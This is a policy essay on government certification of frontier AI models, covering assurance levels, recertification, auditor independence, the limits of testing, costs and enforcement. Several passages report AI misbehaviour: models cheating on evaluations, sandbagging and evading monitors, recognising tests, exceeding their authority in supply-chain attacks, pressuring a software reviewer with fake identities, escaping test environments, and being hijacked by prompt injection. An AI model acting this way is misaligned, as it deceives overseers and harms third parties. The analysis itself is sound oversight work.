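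A company with excellent procedures can still produce a dangerous model, so a regime meant to catch such models would need to examine every model as well as the developer's procedures.

### Before training, before internal use or before release

Only a check before training can ensure that protections are in place when a dangerous ability first appears. But the certifier has no model to test at that stage, so it can judge only the developer's forecast and precautions. *Certified Safe* accepts that a first version of the law might omit this check and add it later, when models have become more attractive to thieves.

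Developers often use a new model internally before they sell it, for example to write code or to help build the next model. A check before internal use would cover that period. The law would have to define where testing ends and use begins, because nobody can test a model without running it. Before the check is complete, the law might allow only the experiments in the certification plan, run on isolated computers. Even this could fail, because the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test.

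A check before release can draw on the most evidence, because the model is finished and the certifier can examine it with the safeguards that customers will encounter. But it comes too late to prevent theft or accidents inside the company before release. An open-weight model can't be recalled once it is released, so refusing certification after that point has little effect, and the certifier should demand stronger evidence beforehand than it would for a hosted model.

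### What evidence should the developer provide?

Test results are the easiest evidence to compare. A rule can specify a test and a pass mark, such as the largest acceptable share of biased answers. But a list of scores does not include the reasons why passing those particular tests makes the model safe to release.

A safety case supplies that explanation. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a particular setting. *Certified Safe* suggests writing it in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that engineers have used for submarines, railways and air traffic control. The diagram starts with the main claim at the top and breaks it into smaller claims, until each is small enough to support with evidence.

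For Larch, the main claim might be that the version on the company's website gives an untrained person no significant help in making a biological weapon. Three smaller claims could support it. The first is that Larch refuses dangerous requests, as experts confirmed by trying to get around the refusals. The second is that the company's monitoring finds and blocks users who keep trying, as a trial with actors showed. The third is that outsiders can't copy the parameters and strip out the safeguards, according to a security inspection. A certifier can challenge each claim separately and look for gaps in the argument. For example, it doesn't cover customers whom the company allows to fine-tune Larch.

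The certifier also has to check how the claims combine. If Larch refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests and monitoring catches 90 per cent of the rest, 1 in 1,000 gets through, assuming the two safeguards fail independently. But a request disguised as a school exercise may get past both, and if most requests that get past the first safeguard also get past the second, the true figure is closer to 1 in 100.

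Process records include training logs, incident reports and minutes of the meetings where managers approved a release. They can show that a company broke its own rules, but not whether those rules were good enough.

With any of these kinds of evidence, it matters how far the certifier relies on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

| Level | Duration | Main basis for the conclusion | What the auditors could still miss |
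|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Usually weeks | Tests of one system and the company's own statements | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that only skilled users can bring out |
| 2: moderate | Months | Evidence the auditors collect themselves | Undisclosed models, and problems in areas they did not sample |
| 3: high | Years | Full access to the company's activities, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, and tampering with hardware |
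| 4: very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they described level 1 as the best that AI evaluators had achieved. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 with enough investment. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more auditing, so their modest view of current practice is more credible.

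The scheme in *Certified Safe*, with its monitored training and full access to the parameters, would probably need something close to level 3. If a law took effect before level 3 was possible, regulators would have to issue certificates on weaker evidence. Certificates issued at level 1 would offer little protection against a developer that hid information, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

### What happens when the model changes?

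A certificate could end after a fixed time, after an incident, or when someone modifies the model. *Certified Safe* sets no expiry date, on the grounds that the frontier moves too quickly for regular renewal to matter. New software around a model can make it more effective, and so more dangerous, without any change to its parameters, so the proposal requires periodic tests. An expiry date would still be useful for models that stay in use for years, since the developer would have to apply again even if the agency had neglected those tests. Revoking a certificate after an incident is also necessary, but the harm may already have happened by then, unless near misses count as incidents.

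Modification is the hardest of these to turn into a rule. Suppose a software firm fine-tunes Larch, after it has been certified, on 1 billion tokens. That takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.002 per cent of the original training compute. Under the European Commission's one-third-of-compute criterion, the firm would take on a provider's duties only if it used more than 10^26 FLOP, or about 17 trillion tokens of further training.

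The Commission did not write that criterion for certificates. As a rule for recertification, it would have one advantage: a company could calculate beforehand whether it applied. But it would miss nearly all fine-tuning, including some of the most dangerous. In a study that *Certified Safe* cites, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

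Another customer might connect Larch to a web browser, a program that runs code and a bank account. This uses no training compute and changes no parameters, yet Larch could now spend money. A rule based on compute would not apply to this change. The deployment card could cover it only if the card listed the tools that customers may connect.

The developer's weekly updates could also add up to a large change without any one of them requiring recertification. Suppose a rule requires recertification when an update raises the model's score on a hacking test by more than 5 percentage points. If each update adds one point, Larch could gain 20 points in 20 weeks without triggering the rule. Each update would therefore have to be compared with the version the certifier examined, not the previous week's. The FDA faces the same problem when a medical device gradually changes from the version the agency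 first reviewed.

Pasfield says that a certification process should define the timing of recertification and the updates that trigger it, but he does not propose a rule. A workable one would have to specify at least the following:

- **What the certificate covers.** Brundage and colleagues suggest naming the version of the model, the settings of its safeguards and the way in which users reach it. The tools it may use belong on the list as well.
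- **How much change is too much.** Compute is easy to count but a poor guide. Rerunning a fixed set of tests after each update would be more informative, though Brundage and colleagues report no consensus on how large a change in capability should count.
- **Who must apply.** The developer can apply for its own updates. When a customer makes the change, the duty could fall on the customer, but the developer of an open-weight model may not even know who its users are.
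- **Whether the model stays in use during the review.** If developers had to wait a month before repairing a newly discovered flaw, users would be exposed to it for that month. *Certified Safe* would let developers notify the agency of safety repairs and keep the model running.
- **Which tests to repeat.** After a significant repair, *Certified Safe* would rerun a representative sample. Change control plans like the FDA's could cover routine updates.

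Brundage and colleagues would check fast-changing things more often. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and review the model after a major release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the model's everyday behaviour. If an assumption behind a certificate stopped being true, the certificate would be downgraded automatically until someone reviewed it. Information security and aviation have comparable rules, but companies in those fields change their products less often.

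### Who pays the certifier?

If developers choose and pay their certifiers, the certifiers have a reason to please them. The AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published a standard, AEF-1, under which an evaluator's payment must not depend on its findings. Brundage and colleagues support that rule but consider it insufficient, because an evaluator may still worry about losing the next contract. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to future models.

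Limiting how much of a certifier's income may come from one client would help keep the certifier independent. Regulators in other fields often become concerned when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. If all clients paid the same amount, a certifier would need at least ten to stay within a 10 per cent limit, or seven to stay within a 15 per cent limit. Few companies build frontier models, so certifiers might have to find other customers or work under a looser limit.

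Certifiers' staff can have conflicts of interest too. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them and still own shares, which are hard to sell quickly if the company is private. Ball suggests requiring certifiers' employees to sell such shares, or limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. Other team members would only have to disclose theirs, and recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks.

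These compromises reflect a shortage of qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time at specialist organisations that evaluate frontier AI. They propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification and additional ones in subjects such as biosecurity, which could also train academic researchers to work as auditors. They also suggest carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practice, because a developer might sue over an unfavourable report.

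The more thorough solution is to stop developers from paying certifiers directly. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, or a regulator could pay from a levy on the industry. Some experimental evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat supports the second idea. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people recheck part of their work. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

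The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from how the auditors were paid. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much simpler than judging an AI model. Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a particular way of paying auditors, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before the auditing business grew much larger.

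## Can today's tests show that a model is safe enough to certify?

To certify an AI model, an evaluator would need a defined hazard, a repeatable measurement, a pass mark and a known error rate. A laboratory that tests drinking water for lead has all four. It knows which substance it is looking for, gets about the same reading if it tests the sample again, compares the reading with a legal limit, and knows how often its method misses lead. Evaluators of AI models have made the most progress in defining hazards and the least in working out error rates, so current tests can often prove that a model has a dangerous ability but can seldom prove that it lacks one.

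### Defining the hazard

Computer hacking is one of the easier hazards to define. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A model starts without login details on a computer connected to the network, and has to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research section. Testers can check objectively whether it has succeeded.

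Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra has a success rate of at least 78 per cent under the same conditions.

Testers can write a test only for a danger they have thought of. AISI describes detecting failures not seen in earlier models as an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

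### Why one model can get very different scores

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

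Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
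|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

All three ways of scoring cheating have drawbacks. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Counting it as success gives the model credit for copied answers. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. If a law had set the limit at 24 hours, Sol would have passed under METR's usual rule and failed under the other two.

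METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI abilities and other test scores from OpenAI, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be correct, but a certifier who reached it the same way would be relying on the developer's own test scores.

Other models cheat too. AISI found attempts to cheat in every model it checked, at rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, as The Decoder reported. These are minimum figures, because the software that looked for cheating may have missed some. Asking the models afterwards did not help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes results.

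The test itself can also be faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, a model repairs real software and automatic checks test the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent), about a sixth of the whole set. Some checks required a particular function name that was not in the instructions, so they rejected correct repairs.

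Other faults made scores too high. The test problems came from public software, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or solutions from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit using AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 problems broken, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken. The best models had scored 80.3 per cent, so if that estimate is right, a model was credited with solving broken problems that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Neither benchmark is a safety test, but OpenAI uses results like these in its safety decisions. Programmers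 can also check code more easily than a certifier could check advice on making a weapon.

### Where should the pass mark be?

Some regulators set a limit on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of British nuclear regulation, which treats a yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 for any member of the public and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to use this way. Instead, they recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable, working out which abilities would push a model past that level, and relying mainly on tests of those abilities.

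Even the second step requires a lot of guesswork. Suppose a government will accept at most one additional successful attack on a water supply each year because of a model, and guesses that 1,000 people will try with the model's help. The model must then raise each person's chance of success by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Even if almost nobody could succeed without help, ruling out a larger increase would take a trial with about 3,000 volunteers in which nobody succeeded.

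Companies mostly define thresholds in words instead, which leaves room for disagreement. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that Astra solved none of the hardest challenges. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, partly because OpenAI's testers found that it had broken out of a browser's protections and taken full control of a hardened operating system. Another certifier could have applied the same threshold and passed the model based on Irregular's result.

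### What a passed test can miss

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing time. AISI has found that letting models use more computation during a test affects how difficult a task they can solve.

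The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, jointly found in 2025 that models increasingly recognise tests. Regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, which programmed diesel engines to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. American regulators certified the cars for years. Nobody has to program an AI model to do this, since it can learn from its training what tests look like. In an April 2026 experiment, an agent that AISI had put in an isolated environment identified the institute by name despite precautions.

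A model might also hide an ability by performing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra could do this without the company's monitors noticing. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it is stronger evidence that Astra can do this than that it tends to.

Such behaviour makes good test results ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A certifier who only counted incidents would rate a model that hid its misbehaviour above one that misbehaved openly.

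Researchers can estimate an error rate by making some models hide an ability and counting how many another team catches. AISI published the results of such an exercise in December 2025, comparing ten detection methods. The error rates apply to deception that researchers planted, and a model that learned to hide an ability during ordinary training might be harder to catch.

### What the Astra results say about the released product

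In September 2026, two tests of how often models exceed their authority ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test, which gave models a difficult or impossible task, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. AISI measured how often models completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on). Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

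Both results may be correct. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the more skilled hacker. The situations also differed. In AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A certifier who had only one of these results could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was safer.

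AISI ran the test in a simulation before Astra's release and switched off its cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous hacking. The 29.2 per cent figure is therefore more relevant to what might happen if these safeguards failed or a thief copied the model without them. It does not estimate how often the released product would attack someone. Astra might also have acted differently in the test because it noticed signs of a simulation.

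The Zero Energy results need similar caution. Testers had again disabled the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models start further inside it than AISI had intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it observed.

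To certify the product, a certifier would need to repeat such tests with the safeguards on and have experts try to get around the safeguards. For an open-weight model, the tests without safeguards would matter more, because users can remove many of them.

Test results can also come too late for a review. AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, almost three months after Astra's release. The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency at most 60 days to review a model, so a review that started before the release would have ended before AISI published them.

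### When the test causes the harm

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test computer through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

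In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes, who refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI found no resulting harm outside the tests.

AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a mistake also made the task look impossible to solve without breaking the rules. The software developer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given this set-up. AISI accepts that its choices contributed, but says it had not expected behaviour this severe. In some other runs, models broke the rules even though they had the information they needed to solve the task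 properly.

Two AI companies had similar accidents that summer. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's tests, after a configuration error left an outside test environment connected to the internet. A certifier would run the same kind of test on many models, including some that their developers do not yet understand well.

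AISI's planned changes suggest what a certifier's test site would need. The site should block internet access, as AISI did when it ran Zero Energy, unless the testers can justify a specific connection. It should also monitor each run live and be able to stop it. The barriers must hold even if the model tries to get through them. Someone should confirm beforehand that the model can solve the task without breaking the rules.

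However, a model tested in isolation may do worse than it would in real use, because human attackers use the internet and the isolated model can't. Testers can build an imitation internet, but this may help the model recognise that it is being tested.

### Tests that changed decisions

Despite these problems, tests have led developers to hold back or repair products. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

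Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tightened its precautions because of the model's hacking ability. It encrypted saved copies, monitored all use of the model with tools, and required the model to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it. It also paused work that did not meet the new rules.

Outside testers can also find specific faults. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but it then combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

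In each case, testers found a problem and somebody acted on it. They could find it without the complete list of dangers or precise error rate they would have needed to declare the model safe.

### Would a certificate give false assurance?

Lyons bases his case against certification on the difference between risk, where people can estimate the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't know what might happen. He points out that developers still cannot eliminate invented answers, even with full access to their models, and doubts that a government programme could do better. Later evidence strengthens his argument. METR could not settle on a figure for an ability it had measured many times, and OpenAI now warns that observing no failures does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings.

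A misleading certificate could also be worse than none. A hospital might drop its own checks because the government had approved a model, and a developer might cite the approval in court after an accident.

Supporters of certification can reply that a certificate could state only that a particular version of a model, with particular safeguards, had passed specified tests for specified hazards, rather than that the model is safe in general. OpenAI's measurements of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, are an example of what such a finding might contain. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of the attacks in one automated test, compared with 96.23 per cent for Sol. A bank could use Astra's figure to estimate its risk. If each attack had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about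 a 19 per cent chance of getting through at least once, so the bank would know that it still needed other protections.

This reply works well for hazards that testers can define and failures that happen often enough to count. It is much weaker for rare disasters, new kinds of failure and abilities that a model might hide. People may also ignore the limits of a narrow certificate, especially if the law requires it for release. Certifiers could reduce that risk by listing the hazards they tested for and avoiding the word "safe". Today's tests give a certifier better grounds for refusing a certificate than for granting one, because one successful attack can justify a refusal, but even many failed attempts cannot rule out that another would succeed.

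### How much testing can governments do?

The US institute (CAISI) and the UK institute (AISI) already test unreleased models, but under voluntary agreements. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023. An early count by Raconteur put its total at 22 models and 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or get them to perform forbidden tasks. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

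These numbers show that governments can examine the leading models from a few companies, but not that the institutes could examine every model under a broad law or meet the standard that a legally binding decision would require. AISI's staff already have to check transcripts for cheating, and the institute warns that faster releases could leave outside evaluators too little time to do this properly.

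New tests are also slow to build. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt, and a typical run cost $168. AISI now has to build a harder test to find out how much more these models can do.

Private evaluators could add capacity, but they currently lack the independence and access that a certifier would need. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR also says checking whether models are merely learning to evade a developer's monitoring would require deep access to the developer's internal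 systems, which evaluators do not normally get in pre-release tests.

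## What would certification cost, and could it be enforced?

Certifying a model would probably cost the largest AI developers no more than a few per cent of what they spend on training it, but it could cost a university or small company several times as much as the training. Enforcement would also be uneven, because the US government can get an American company to switch off a hosted model within a day but has almost no power over a small open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

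### What an assessment costs

The most detailed cost estimate comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. It used Californian salaries and interviews with experts to estimate the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the most demanding version then under negotiation.

| Item | Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Model trained with 10^26 FLOP |
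|---|---|---|
| Extra internal testing (five staff, for 3 or 5.3 months) | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The shares are so low partly because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips, which a developer can use again. It put the investment in GPT-4 at €457 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reproduces Epoch AI's estimate that the training run alone cost about $41 million. Compliance would cost about €1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the full investment but between 2 and 3 per cent of the cost of the training run. The Future Society also guessed the price of outside evaluation, because academics and non-profits did most of that work and did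 not charge market rates. A scheme like *Certified Safe*, with inspectors present during training, would cost more.

Certifiers' own fees are fairly low. *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), from the British certification company BSI, lists prices for certifying high-risk systems under the AI Act, though BSI did not yet have authority to certify them. BSI would charge €2,390 a day to assess a company's quality management and €4,356 a day to examine documentation, data and models. Five days of assessing quality management and ten days of examining the rest, plus the application fee and the lowest annual fee, would come to about €65,000.

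Preparing for the assessment can cost much more. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, estimated that a new quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year. Critics of the AI Act included this cost when they calculated the burden on small businesses. The Commission's staff left it out because most companies making AI systems already had quality management in place, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). A university laboratory is less likely to have it than a company that makes medical devices.

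There is no established price yet for auditing a whole frontier developer. NetChoice, an industry group, objected to Illinois's audit law, arguing that the auditors, methods and standards did not exist. If an audit took 20 specialists a full year at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million. Illinois requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so this would be less than 2 per cent of their revenue. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training programmes for the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. If those projections are right, a $10 million audit will become a smaller share of the training budget.

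### The same bill for a 12-billion-parameter model

Now suppose a university trains a model with 12 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. That takes

6 × (1.2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.44 × 10^23 FLOP.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites an estimate that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million. At the same price per operation, the university's computing would cost $144,000. The Future Society's lower total, €823,662 (about $890,000 in 2023), is about six times that amount. Its higher total, about $1.5 million, would add only 1.5 per cent to the cost of the $100 million model.

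A small model might need less testing, and the comparison leaves out the researchers' salaries. But even if certification cost a tenth as much, it would add about 60 per cent to the university's computing bill. The university might also have free computing time on a public supercomputer, which it could not use to pay a certifier. A start-up could try to recover the money from customers, but a university that gives its model away has none. It might decide to publish a paper without the model, or to train a model with 9.9 billion parameters instead.

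### Would certification protect the biggest companies?

Chamber of Progress, a coalition with corporate partners in the technology industry, objected in *New state agency would be required to certify AI models* that California's SB 1047 "effectively cements the biggest tech players as winners of the AI race". It also pointed out that the bill's first version applied to models that outperformed those already subject to certification. A new company could therefore avoid the rules by building a worse model. Ball adds that a fixed threshold set at today's frontier will come to cover smaller firms as the frontier advances.

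Large companies may also gain influence over the regulator, which economists call regulatory capture. They might use that influence to weaken the standard or to make it too expensive for rivals to meet. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act but dropped it after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence. Illinois kept its requirement despite heavy lobbying, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. The two companies may have considered audits useful, or known that they could afford them more easily than their competitors.

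Favouritism is also possible without a certification law. In spring 2026 the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to its Mythos model. The policy analyst Neil Chilson warned that informal decisions like this can be worse than formal rules because they favour people with connections, as the blogger thezvi reports in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. In June, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the government approved each customer, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*. A certification law could at least make the standard public and give companies a right of appeal.

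Legislators can reduce the burden on small developers by exempting them, requiring lighter checks or charging lower fees. The revenue threshold in Illinois, described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), would exempt the university. It would also exempt a company with billions of dollars from investors but few sales, however dangerous its model. The FDA charges small device makers lower fees, and BSI offers smaller companies discounts of 10 to 20 per cent.

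The government could also pay for the tests, but outside evaluation makes up only an eighth of The Future Society's lower total, so the university would still have to pay about €720,000. The government would have to help with the internal work as well, for example by supplying ready-made tests and documentation templates. A high trigger would be simpler. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* counts fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10^25 operations in early 2025, and all of them could probably have afforded a certificate. A 10-billion-parameter trigger would cover far more developers.

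### Enforcement against a hosted model

Fines, like fees, burden small developers more than large ones. California, New York and Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation of their frontier AI laws, and New York and Illinois up to $3 million for a repeat, according to DLA Piper (2026). A $1 million fine is 1 per cent of a $100 million training run but about seven times the university's computing bill. Losing the right to sell a model would deter a large company much more than a fine.

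The federal government has already shown it can stop a hosted model quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, after it and Anthropic agreed on safeguards.

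### Open-weight models

A law can prohibit an American developer from publishing an open-weight model without a certificate. If the developer publishes it anyway, a court can order sites such as Hugging Face to remove it. The law can also bar cloud companies from running the model and businesses from selling products based on it. These measures would prevent most commercial use, but they would not delete the copies on people's own computers. Users could still remove the model's safeguards, and Ball notes that the developer often cannot monitor how they use it. He still thinks the benefits of open models probably outweigh the added risks for now.

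Enforcement would be hardest against the smaller models that a 10-billion-parameter threshold would catch. At two bytes per parameter, a 12-billion-parameter model takes up 24 gigabytes. Users can compress it to about 6 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A 1-trillion-parameter model compressed the same way still takes up about 500 gigabytes, so most users would have to rent computers to run it. The government could regulate the companies that rent them out, but those companies do not usually inspect what their customers run. They could look for the digital fingerprint of a banned file, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint.

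Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models reached the same overall ability as closed ones about three months later on average. If that is still true, refusing a certificate to a closed model would keep its abilities from the public for only a few months, unless the law could also stop the open-weight models that caught up.

### Foreign developers

A developer in China can publish a model on a Chinese website without an American certificate. If it has no staff, property or customers in the United States, American courts have little power over it. They can still act against American websites that copy the model, cloud companies that run it and businesses that build products on it. A foreign company that wants American customers would have a reason to apply for a certificate. Criminals could download the model anyway, so a ban on uncertified models would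 mostly affect people who obey the law.

State laws face another problem when the developer is in a different state. DLA Piper notes that New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while the California and Illinois laws do not specify how much a developer must do there to be covered. In a lawsuit against Colorado over a different AI law, xAI argued that a state may not regulate development outside its borders, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). A federal certification law would avoid that objection, because the constitutional rule xAI relied on restricts only the states.

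### Models that never leave the company

If the law requires a certificate only for release, a developer can use a dangerous model internally indefinitely. This gap comes more from the law's wording than from a limit on the government's power, because inspectors can reach an American company's offices, records and employees. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) reports that the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the government has already restricted internal use, though under export law and without certification.

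Finding out that the model exists is harder. The company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues recommend might uncover it. Employees could also report hidden models. The California and Illinois laws protect employees who raise concerns, but New York's does not. Cloud companies could report very large training runs. But training the university's 12-billion-parameter model takes only about 1/700 of 10^26 FLOP, and a large company could easily hide such a run among its ordinary work.

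### Is a licence to publish a model a prior restraint?

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, government orders or licensing rules that stop speech before it happens. Whether this doctrine protects AI models depends partly on whether a model's parameters are speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, challenged a rule requiring him to get a government licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal judge ruled that code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the restrictions were unconstitutional. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing was never completed, so the case did not settle the question.

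In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not its weights, which are instructions to a machine. They still advise legislators to assume that it protects both. On that assumption, they would treat certification as an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI, so their conclusion that certification could survive in court may be optimistic.

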